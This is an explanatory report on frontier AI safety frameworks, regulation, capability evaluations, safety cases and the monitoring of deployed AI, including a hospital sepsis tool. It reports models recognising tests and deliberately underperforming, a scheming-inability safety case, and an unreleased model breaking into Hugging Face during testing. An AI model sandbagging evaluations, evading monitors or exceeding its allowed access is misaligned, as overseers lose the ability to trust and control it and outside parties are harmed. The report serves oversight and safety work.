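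Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for each critical level. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. If a model reaches the threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review the response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison.

Anthropic has changed its framework the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that from 2023 the company promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would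 set the pace. A person who led the rewrite adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

The argument is reasonable, but it removes the promise where it would matter most. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. Neither condition holds in a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. If it justifies going ahead mainly by the risk that other companies create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps appoint the board, must approve the risk report.

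The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard these thresholds are to define. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed would square the yearly gain. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the gain is ninefold. At double speed they would fit two such years into one, and the gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't met if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere, even if progress would have collapsed without them.

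### Two thresholds reached in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one form of training for its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was on hold. By 1 September it had more evidence and concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra met the Critical threshold.

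The threshold had real effects in this case, because OpenAI acted on a doubt instead of waiting for proof and accepted delays to its research. But its framework called for a halt until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI continued some Astra training and testing under the new controls while it was still defining stronger ones. It could argue that it had specified enough for the work that continued, but it had known since at least April 2025 that it would need these safeguards and was still working them out when it already had the model.

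Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research, based on its expectations of future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements can both be true, because the assessment concerned a single model and the statement to investors concerned the company's rate of progress.

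The difference may affect whether Anthropic needs an outside review. Anthropic must have a risk report reviewed externally if the report covers "highly capable" models and the company has removed important information from the public version. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. On a literal reading of this definition, a finding about models that don't exist yet doesn't make any current model highly capable, so the review requirement might not apply yet.

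Anthropic obtained a review of part of its August report from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The two organisations had much of the same evidence and agreed about the danger, but disagreed about the threshold.

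### The EU code of practice

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly those capable enough to cause harm across society. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how developers can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the act apply whether or not a developer signs.

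Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter promise to assess risk continuously throughout a model's life cycle, including during development. They run lighter tests at trigger points they set in advance, based for example on time, computing power, stage of development or the tools a model can use. A developer might repeat a few automated tests each time it doubles the computing power spent on training, and again before it connects the model to the internet.

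Before placing the model on the market, the developer must complete a full assessment, which means identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It sets out the result in a model report for the Commission's AI Office, with its reasons for accepting the risks and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must update the report if something undermines those reasons, such as a serious incident or a new ability, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

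Under the chapter, signatories also assign separate people within the company to oversee systemic risks, to manage them, to support and monitor that work, and to check independently that it is adequate. They have qualified outside evaluators test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable while there are few such evaluators, but developers could come to rely on it routinely.

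OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, publicly summarizes how the company meets the code. It covers cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, with three risk tiers for most of them. Its threshold for serious harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, much lower than the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's work on harmful manipulation is still at an early stage, and the company expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. OpenAI also writes that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which is weaker than the code's commitment to continuous assessment.

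The duties for new models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, require safeguards, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the high-risk duties. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

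### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the part outside evaluators played. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

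New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to resemble the Californian law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Framework and a report on each model | Public framework and a report with each new model | Public framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
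| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

Neither state sets a level of risk that a model must not exceed. The Californian law instead turns a company's published promises into duties and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This gives outsiders something to enforce, but a company can avoid trouble by promising less. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million in the EU, but would hardly notice a Californian fine of $1 million.

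### What an evaluation can establish

All these frameworks and laws depend on tests of what a model can do. Success in a realistic test is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. The testers may have prompted the model poorly, allowed too few attempts or withheld a tool that real users will have. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its early tests and found that some had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, but it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

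Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of 20 dangerous tasks on any one attempt. If testers try each task once, they have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no successes. But a user who tries just one of the tasks 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

How reassuring it is when a model fails a test for an ability depends on how often a model with that ability would fail. Suppose testers think beforehand that there is an even chance that the model has the ability, and that a model without it always fails.

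| Test | Chance that an able model fails | Chance that the model is able, given that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each of 20 tasks | 67% | 40% |
| Many attempts, with good tools | 5% | 5% |
| The same, with a 20% chance that an able model recognises the test and holds back | 24% | 19% |

More attempts and better tools solve the problem in the first row but not the one in the last row. If a capable model holds back in one test out of five, no number of attempts within that test can bring the final figure below about 17%.

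OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because users keep finding better tools and prompts. It also recognizes that its automated tests can overstate what a model can do, because they measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability. A model that answers written questions about laboratory work may still be of little help in carrying it out. OpenAI therefore also uses human experts and more expensive outside tests before it decides.

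Models' ability to recognise tests is now a practical problem. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already includes, as an example, a model that can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed to. A model that acts properly in a simulated workplace may be well behaved, or it may have recognised the simulation, and evaluators cannot tell which from test scores alone.

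Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes abilities and behaviour that undermine human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. It calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

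When a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI's rule is to find a way of testing that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. The second option is safer, but if the assumed limit is above a threshold, the company has to apply the safeguards to a model that may not need them. Anthropic faced a milder form of this problem in February 2026, when it said that confidently ruling out its research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, even though it believed the model was below the threshold.

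### The safety case

If no single test can determine whether a model should be released, its developer has to explain why all the evidence together justifies release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress that a safety case must be defensible and tied to a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

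Google DeepMind published one of the clearest examples in 2025. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. The argument had two parts:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

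If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines both. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and for being unusually open about possible weaknesses. They also found that the case lacked several things engineers in other safety-critical industries would expect.

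| What the reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| A risk target | No definition of "severe harm", and no explanation of why the case excluded lesser harms |
| Links from tests to requirements | No published analysis of hazards from which DeepMind could have derived safety requirements for the tests to check |
| A summary of residual risk | DeepMind named possible objections but neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable |
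| Reassessment triggers | No account of what behaviour would make the case invalid |

The last gap is serious because the argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and, as the reviewers point out, developers are trying to improve some of them. A useful assistant needs to understand its situation, so an argument that depends on the model lacking this understanding will eventually stop holding. DeepMind should be able to describe the test result that would show that this has happened.

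The reviewers also doubted the first statement in the argument. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm inside a company, so an AI system would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues responded with two accidents that required no stealth, only access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012, an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

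The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two, because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that accidents differ from deliberate, hidden action. But a harmful change that looks like an honest mistake might pass the same controls, so the examples still weaken the claim that only an exceptionally stealthy model could do great damage.

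The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities in these tests, but weak support for the more important claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

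DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had the chance to comment on a draft, but the review's main text contains no rebuttal. Its best defence is probably that it may have written the case only as research, a possibility the reviewers raise themselves. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on release, and they judged it by the standard for a release decision. They also attribute the gaps to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular. If the case was research, it served its purpose, since others could find its faults. The review would then be little evidence of how DeepMind decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro.

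OpenAI has since moved in the same direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, remain an aspiration.

### Who checks the developer

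Outside evaluators need both access to information and freedom to publish, and it is hard to get both. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and much other confidential data, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. METR could still disclose that information had been removed and whether it affected METR's findings. Barrett and colleagues relied almost entirely on published material, so they spent much of their time reconstructing a system description and a hazard analysis that DeepMind may already have had.

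Anthropic's policy requires external reviews, and its rules for them are fairly strict on conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on work for such companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. However, Anthropic proposes the reviewers and publishes its own decision whatever they conclude, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in most cases. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days, whereas the DeepMind review took three months, though a larger team with better access could have been quicker.

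Anthropic also plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This would improve access, but evaluators who work next to the staff every day may find it harder to stay detached, so it matters who pays them and whether they can publish without permission.

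Developers also increasingly use AI to check AI. Anthropic's August report includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it is not independent, because the report is partly about whether models like Claude can be trusted. Bengio and colleagues warn that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight that companies have handed to AI systems.

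### Use inside the company before release

A decision on release comes too late for some risks, because a developer's staff use a new model for months before customers do. During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. In any framework that matches safeguards to measured ability, underestimating a model's ability leads to safeguards that are too weak.

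The rules on internal use are weaker than those on release. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from sabotage or automated research, than any it has already analysed. The model could therefore be used for a month, plus the time taken to reach that finding, before the analysis is published. The summaries that California requires go to the state, not to the public. The EU code requires a model report only when a developer places the model on the market.

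OpenAI has tightened its practice since the break-in. In August 2026 it described new monitoring for reinforcement learning and for tests that involve tools, which it requires for every model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass suspicious cases on to more thorough checks. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs.

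A company could also keep its strongest model for its own staff. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the model would not undergo most of the outside checks that come with release. The risk of sabotage would also remain. Anthropic expects it to arise first inside the major AI companies, where a model could influence its successors' training and the evidence about their safety.

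### Thresholds, safety cases and numerical limits

The main argument for thresholds is that they make a company decide before it has a finished product to sell. They are also simple enough for employees and journalists to follow, so outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct in August with its written rule. Their weakness is that they measure only ability, which is one part of risk. The same model is more dangerous with internet access, and two abilities below their thresholds may be dangerous together. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind's categories do not cover a person misusing a model that is also pursuing aims of its own.

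A safety case can deal with such combinations because it concerns a particular system in a particular setting. It also lets readers see which assumption to challenge. But the developer writes it, usually hoping to conclude that the system is safe, and a long, orderly argument can persuade people even when it is wrong. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe and write the strongest opposing case they can. Barrett and colleagues also want evidence about the company, such as how it manages changes and whether staff can raise concerns, because aviation and medicine never rely on product tests alone.

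Supporters of numerical limits can fairly object that both methods leave "acceptable" undefined. The laws and frameworks described here specify how severe a catastrophe must be, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion, but set no maximum probability for one. A number would allow comparison between companies and show how risks add up. For example, if each developer had to keep the chance of a disaster below one in 10,000 a year, ten developers that just met this limit would together create a chance of about 1% per decade. A government could decide whether that was too much.

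It is hard to show that anyone meets such a limit. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30,000 years of operation without a disaster to support the claim from experience alone. Any estimate would therefore rest on expert judgement about events that have never happened, and a company under commercial pressure could adjust that estimate. Numbers are more useful for the parts of an argument that people can test, such as how many of 1,000 staged attacks a safeguard stops. A developer can include those figures in its safety case, state the result at which the case would fail, and give the overall probability as a range, with reasons.

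The provider of the sepsis tool will see little of this material, because much of it is confidential and almost none concerns hospitals. The provider can still ask the developer which version of the model the published tests covered, whether the model had the same tools in those tests as it will have in the hospital, and what changes would lead the developer to reassess it. If the developer replaces the model without notice, the provider's own tests of how the model reads referral letters no longer apply either.

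## Monitoring systems in use

The provider would notice such a replacement only if somebody were watching how the sepsis tool behaves on the wards. Monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly after release to check whether the evidence from testing still holds. The provider and the hospital have to plan it before launch, because they may need logs from March to explain why the tool missed a patient in June.

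There is little agreement on how to monitor deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three NIST workshops and a review of 87 publications. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is running, how people use it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its large-scale effects are. Workshop participants asked who should monitor and how often, and one asked whether "continuous" monitoring really has to be continuous.

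### What goes into a plan

A practical plan, according to *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, covers what to measure, how often, in which patients, and what happens when a result passes a limit. It also sets a minimum number of patients, because a percentage from eight patients means very little. The same playbook suggests monthly reviews as a routine and closer monitoring after important updates. For the sepsis tool, a plan might look like this:

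| Measure | How often | Level that raises an alarm | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the patient records | Every minute | No data from a ward for ten minutes | Nurse in charge, who starts manual screening |
| Records with no temperature or blood pressure | Daily | Twice the share at release | Hospital's data team |
| Make-up of each input, such as the age of blood tests | Monthly | Stability index above 0.1 | Provider |
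| Number of alarms | Weekly | Fewer than 13 or more than 41 | Hospital's clinical lead |
| Correct alarms that staff dismiss | Monthly | More than 2% over the past year | Ward managers |
| Missed cases that staff also overlook | Quarterly | More than 13% over the past year | Hospital's safety lead |
| Detection rate | After each confirmed case | Running score of 30 (explained below) | Provider and safety lead |

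The tool raises about 27 alarms in an average week, and the limits of 13 and 41 are three standard deviations on either side. These limits would reveal only a large fault. If the tool stopped working on one ward in ten, the weekly count would fall to about 24, which is well within the limits, so the plan includes a separate check of each ward's connection.

For every patient, the log should record the tool's version, the time, the inputs as the tool received them, the risk score, whether an alarm appeared on the screen, and how staff responded. It should keep the original inputs because a doctor may correct the patient's record an hour later, which would erase the reason for a missed case. The log also has to include patients who had no alarm, since the missed cases are among them. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Buscemi and colleagues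 add a check that nobody can alter the log unnoticed.

Each alarm needs a named person with the authority to act and a deputy to cover holidays. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that organisations often had no plan for responding to an anomaly once they found it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), senior clinicians and safety teams interpret the signals and have to distinguish random variation from a real problem. They meet weekly or monthly, and after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a system update.

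### Changes in inputs, in case numbers and in meaning

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three of the changes that the term "drift" covers.

| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The risk that goes with a given record | The laboratory slows down, so the tool works with older blood tests |
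| Label shift | The share of patients with the condition | What those patients' records look like | In a bad winter, sepsis rises from 6% to 9% of admissions |
| Concept drift | The relation between inputs and outcomes | The inputs | A new guideline changes which patients count as having sepsis |

The hospital can detect covariate shift without knowing who had sepsis, because it only has to compare today's inputs with those at release. It needs to know the outcomes to detect pure concept drift, because the records look the same and the tool raises the same number of alarms even though more of its answers are wrong.

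Label shift is in between. If *s* is the share of admissions with sepsis, the tool should raise an alarm for a share of

0.8 × *s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*) = 0.1 + 0.7 × *s*

of all patients. At 6% sepsis this gives 14.2%. If the alarm rate rises to 16.3%, the hospital can solve for *s* and get 9%. But the calculation assumes that the tool still detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. The same 16.3% would appear if sepsis had stayed at 6% and the tool now wrongly flagged about 12% of the others. The hospital needs outcomes to tell a bad winter from a worse tool.

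Real changes also tend to happen together. A new group of doctors may use new shorthand and see sicker patients. Dolin and colleagues point out that tests for covariate shift assume a stable relation between inputs and outcomes, which usually can't be verified without testing it.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check credit scores. The analyst divides an input into categories and compares the share of patients in each at release, *e*, with the share now, *a*:

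PSI = sum over all categories of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*)

Suppose the hospital groups patients by the age of their latest blood test.

| Age of blood test | At release | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 50% | 35% | 0.053 |
| 6 to 24 hours | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 24 hours | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.137 |

A PSI of about 0.14 is between the customary cut-offs of 0.1 for a warning and 0.25 for a major change. Neither cut-off corresponds to a fixed chance of a false alarm or to a particular amount of harm.

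With few patients, chance alone can produce a warning. If a small unit admits 30 patients a month, an input with three categories will exceed 0.1 in about one month in five, even if nothing has changed. With the whole hospital's monthly admissions of about 830, this almost never happens.

The PSI can also stay low despite a serious change. Suppose 0.1% of notes used the unfamiliar shorthand at release and 3% do now. The PSI is just under 0.1, too low to trigger a warning, even though the tool may be missing half of the sepsis cases among patients whose notes use the shorthand. It is therefore better for the provider to set a limit for each input based on how strongly the tool depends on it.

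Testing many inputs produces frequent false alarms. If the provider tests 40 inputs every week at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect two false alarms a week, or about 100 a year. If the inputs vary independently, 87% of weeks will have at least one, and staff will soon stop investigating. Testing each input at the 0.125% level (5% divided by 40) keeps the chance of any false alarm in a week to 5% at most, but small real changes then take longer to find. Dolin and colleagues favour methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, and that adapt as new results arrive.

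Even a real change in the inputs may do no harm, so Dolin and colleagues propose testing first whether the data have changed, and then whether performance has fallen by more than a margin clinicians chose in advance.

### Waiting for outcomes

The second stage is slow because one month has too few cases to reliably distinguish a real decline from chance. If detection falls from 80% to 70%, the tool will detect about 35 of an average month's 50 sepsis cases instead of 40. At 80% detection, the standard deviation of the monthly count is √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.8, so 35 is within ordinary variation. An unchanged tool would detect 35 or fewer cases in about 6% of months.

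| Period | Cases | Expected at 80% | Expected at 70% | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 50 | 40 | 35 | 1.8 |
| Two months | 100 | 80 | 70 | 2.5 |
| Four months | 200 | 160 | 140 | 3.5 |

After four months the fall is hard to dismiss, but by then the tool has missed 20 more patients than it should have. If reviewers need six weeks after discharge to confirm who had sepsis, the hospital learns this only after five and a half months.

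These figures also depend on the hospital finding every sepsis case, including those in patients for whom no alarm sounded. There are 8,580 such admissions a year, and 120 of them involve sepsis. A nurse who read 300 of those records at random would find about four cases. Dolin and colleagues recommend choosing more carefully which records to review. Suppose half of the missed cases are among the tenth of these patients with the highest risk scores. Reading 300 records from that tenth would find about 21 cases. The hospital would still need to review some records from the other nine tenths, because a patient whose notes the tool misread may have a very low score. It would also have to weight the results to reflect how it chose the records.

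Averages can also hide variation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites an AI system for diagnosing COVID-19 whose AUROC was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across quarters of that period. Someone who checked only the best quarter would have overestimated the system's performance.

### Looking again and again

Testing a tool's detection rate every month increases the chance of a false alarm. If each test uses a 5% significance level, a tool whose detection rate has not changed has a 46% chance of failing at least one test in a year.

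A control chart avoids this by building the repetition into the limit. One type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, suits the sepsis tool well:

1. Start at zero.
2. Add 3 for every sepsis case the tool misses.
3. Subtract 1 for every case it detects, but never go below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 30.

At 80% detection, the average step is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the score keeps falling back towards zero. At 70%, the average step is +0.2, so the score climbs. With a limit of 30, an unchanged tool raises a false alarm about once in 2,650 cases, or every four and a half years. If detection falls to 70%, the alarm comes after about 118 cases on average, or a little over two months. A lower limit would detect the fall sooner but cause more false alarms.

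Sequential tests offer a firmer guarantee against false alarms. One such test starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for every miss (0.3 ÷ 0.2) and by 0.875 for every detection (0.7 ÷ 0.8), and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true detection rate is still 80%, the chance of an alarm is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. But good months delay a later alarm. After a year at 80%, the score would be so small that a fall to 70% would typically take another 13 months to show. The CUSUM chart doesn't have this problem because its score never drops below zero, so it is better for a tool that works well at first and may decline later.

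### Sharing data between hospital and provider

A provider with several customers can find some problems much faster. Ten hospitals of this size see 500 sepsis cases a month. If an update lowered detection from 80% to 70% at all ten, the tool would detect 350 cases instead of 400, a gap of more than five standard deviations in one month. But if detection fell at only one hospital, the total would be 395, a drop too small to notice. The provider therefore has to examine both the total and each hospital's results.

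Article 72 of the AI Act will make the provider responsible for collecting such data, but hospitals hold most of what it needs. According to earlier studies that Rao and colleagues quote, developers of general-purpose models do not know how people use the models unless deployers tell them, and privacy promises and data protection law can prevent sharing. For most purposes, the hospital can send counts of cases, detections, false alarms and dismissed alarms for each version of the tool and each ward, instead of patient records. In return, the provider should report changes to the model and problems at other hospitals. The contract can set a monthly date for both reports.

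Microsoft has adopted a similar internal rule. When it deploys AI applications from other companies, its teams must monitor them through logs, usage data and user feedback, and report incidents and changes in performance to the developer where appropriate.

### Language models and agents

The sepsis tool's alarms can be checked against what happens to the patient, but no later event shows whether a language model summarised a referral letter well, so somebody has to read both the letter and the summary. A random sample is the best way to estimate how often the model fails, but it can miss rare errors. If 1% of summaries contain a serious error, a nurse who reads 100 a month has only a 63% chance of finding at least one that month.

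Many organisations therefore use a second model to grade the first. This covers every summary, but the grader's own errors can swamp the result. Suppose the model writes 1,000 summaries a month and gets ten wrong. The grader catches nine of those and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, which is about 50. It reports an error rate of 5.9%, six times the true figure, and only 15% of the summaries it flags are bad. If the provider knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the estimate:

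true rate = (share flagged − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05)

But if the grader begins to flag 6% of good summaries instead of 5%, the corrected estimate rises from 1% to 2.2%, although the summaries are no worse. The provider therefore has to keep checking the grader against human readers, using samples of both the summaries it passed and those it flagged. A grader built on the same model that writes the summaries may also miss the same kinds of error as that model.

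User reports reveal problems nobody thought to measure, but they cannot show how common a problem is. Participants in the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and most of those who answered to be unhappy. Reports also take work to sort. Microsoft classified 28% of the AI cases it handled in 2025 as "not a vulnerability".

Monitoring an agent requires a record of its actions as well as its words. For example, the agent that collects laboratory results might save a note that one laboratory is always late, and skip it from then on. It would then behave differently than it did in testing, even though no developer had changed the model. To address this problem, international experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 called for continuous checks that an agent still has the properties that testers confirmed. They want these checks to run independently of the agent instead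 of relying on its own account.

For the laboratory agent, such a check is cheap. The agent may report eight successful collections a day, but the laboratory's server keeps its own log, and a simple program can compare the two. The experts also recommend:

- logging the inputs, each call to an outside tool with its details, the result, and the plans the agent rejected;
- identifying each agent and the person who authorised it;
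- isolating one session from another, and saving copies of the agent's memory so that staff can restore an earlier state.

The logs need protection because they may contain patient data. A model's written reasoning is useful but not conclusive, since research by Anthropic suggests that it does not always match what produced the answer. The experts describe their findings as exploratory. Practices for groups of agents that work together are the least developed, and an agent that does its own job correctly can still pass an error on to the next one.

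People cannot approve every action of an agent that takes thousands a day. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have warned the US government of approval fatigue, in which users who see many requests begin to accept them without reading them. Anthropic's data on its own agents are somewhat more encouraging. Experienced users let the agent act without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often.

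### Loosening oversight in stages

One way to monitor an AI system is to check everything it does at first, and less as evidence accumulates. Utah began trying this in October 2026 with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a visit to a doctor. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by doctors.

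| Stage | What the doctor does | What the check can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it goes out | Prevents an error from reaching the patient |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews each decision afterwards | Finds every error, but perhaps after treatment has begun |
| After that | Checks a sample every week | Estimates how often errors occur |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets up a twelve-month pilot in which the state waives certain rules but does not endorse the product.

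By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would still be compatible with a true error rate of 3%, and 500 with a rate of 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, which rarely do lasting damage, but not for a system that ordered strong antibiotics for suspected sepsis. To show that fewer than one order in 1,000 was dangerous, doctors would have to review about 3,000 in a row without finding a dangerous one.

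The weekly sample usually catches frequent errors quickly but can miss rare ones for weeks. Suppose a doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week. If 5% of all prescriptions are wrong, the doctor has a 64% chance of finding an error in the first week. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 18%, and the doctor takes more than five weeks on average to find the first error.

Utah had already approved Doctronic's AI system for renewing existing prescriptions. A doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by drug class is sensible, because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence that the system renews antidepressants correctly. However, a 10% sample misses about nine in ten errors. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter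 of concern about the pilot, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Staged oversight is a reasonable method if the results of each stage, not just the number of patients, decide whether the next stage begins. Doctors also have to keep reading the prescriptions, but a doctor who has approved 90 correct ones may look less carefully at the next ten. It would be worth including a few deliberately wrong ones to see whether the doctor notices. The patient count should start again after a major change to the model, since the earlier reviews concerned a different version.

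### How far hospitals monitor in practice

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 US hospitals and estimated that 81% used AI in 2025. About 70% used it to predict risks for patients on the wards, as the sepsis tool does.

In 2024, only 58.1% of hospitals that used machine learning evaluated and monitored it after introducing it, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*.

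| Hospitals that checked most or all of their models for | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% |

The trend is upward, but the hospitals reported on themselves, and a hospital could check most of its models but omit the most important one. A single accuracy check also counts as much as a control chart. The review that cites the COVID-19 system adds that most of the hospitals that monitored their models lacked continuous drift detection. This evidence is weak because the review takes its figures from other work and calls 47.4% a majority in the same passage.

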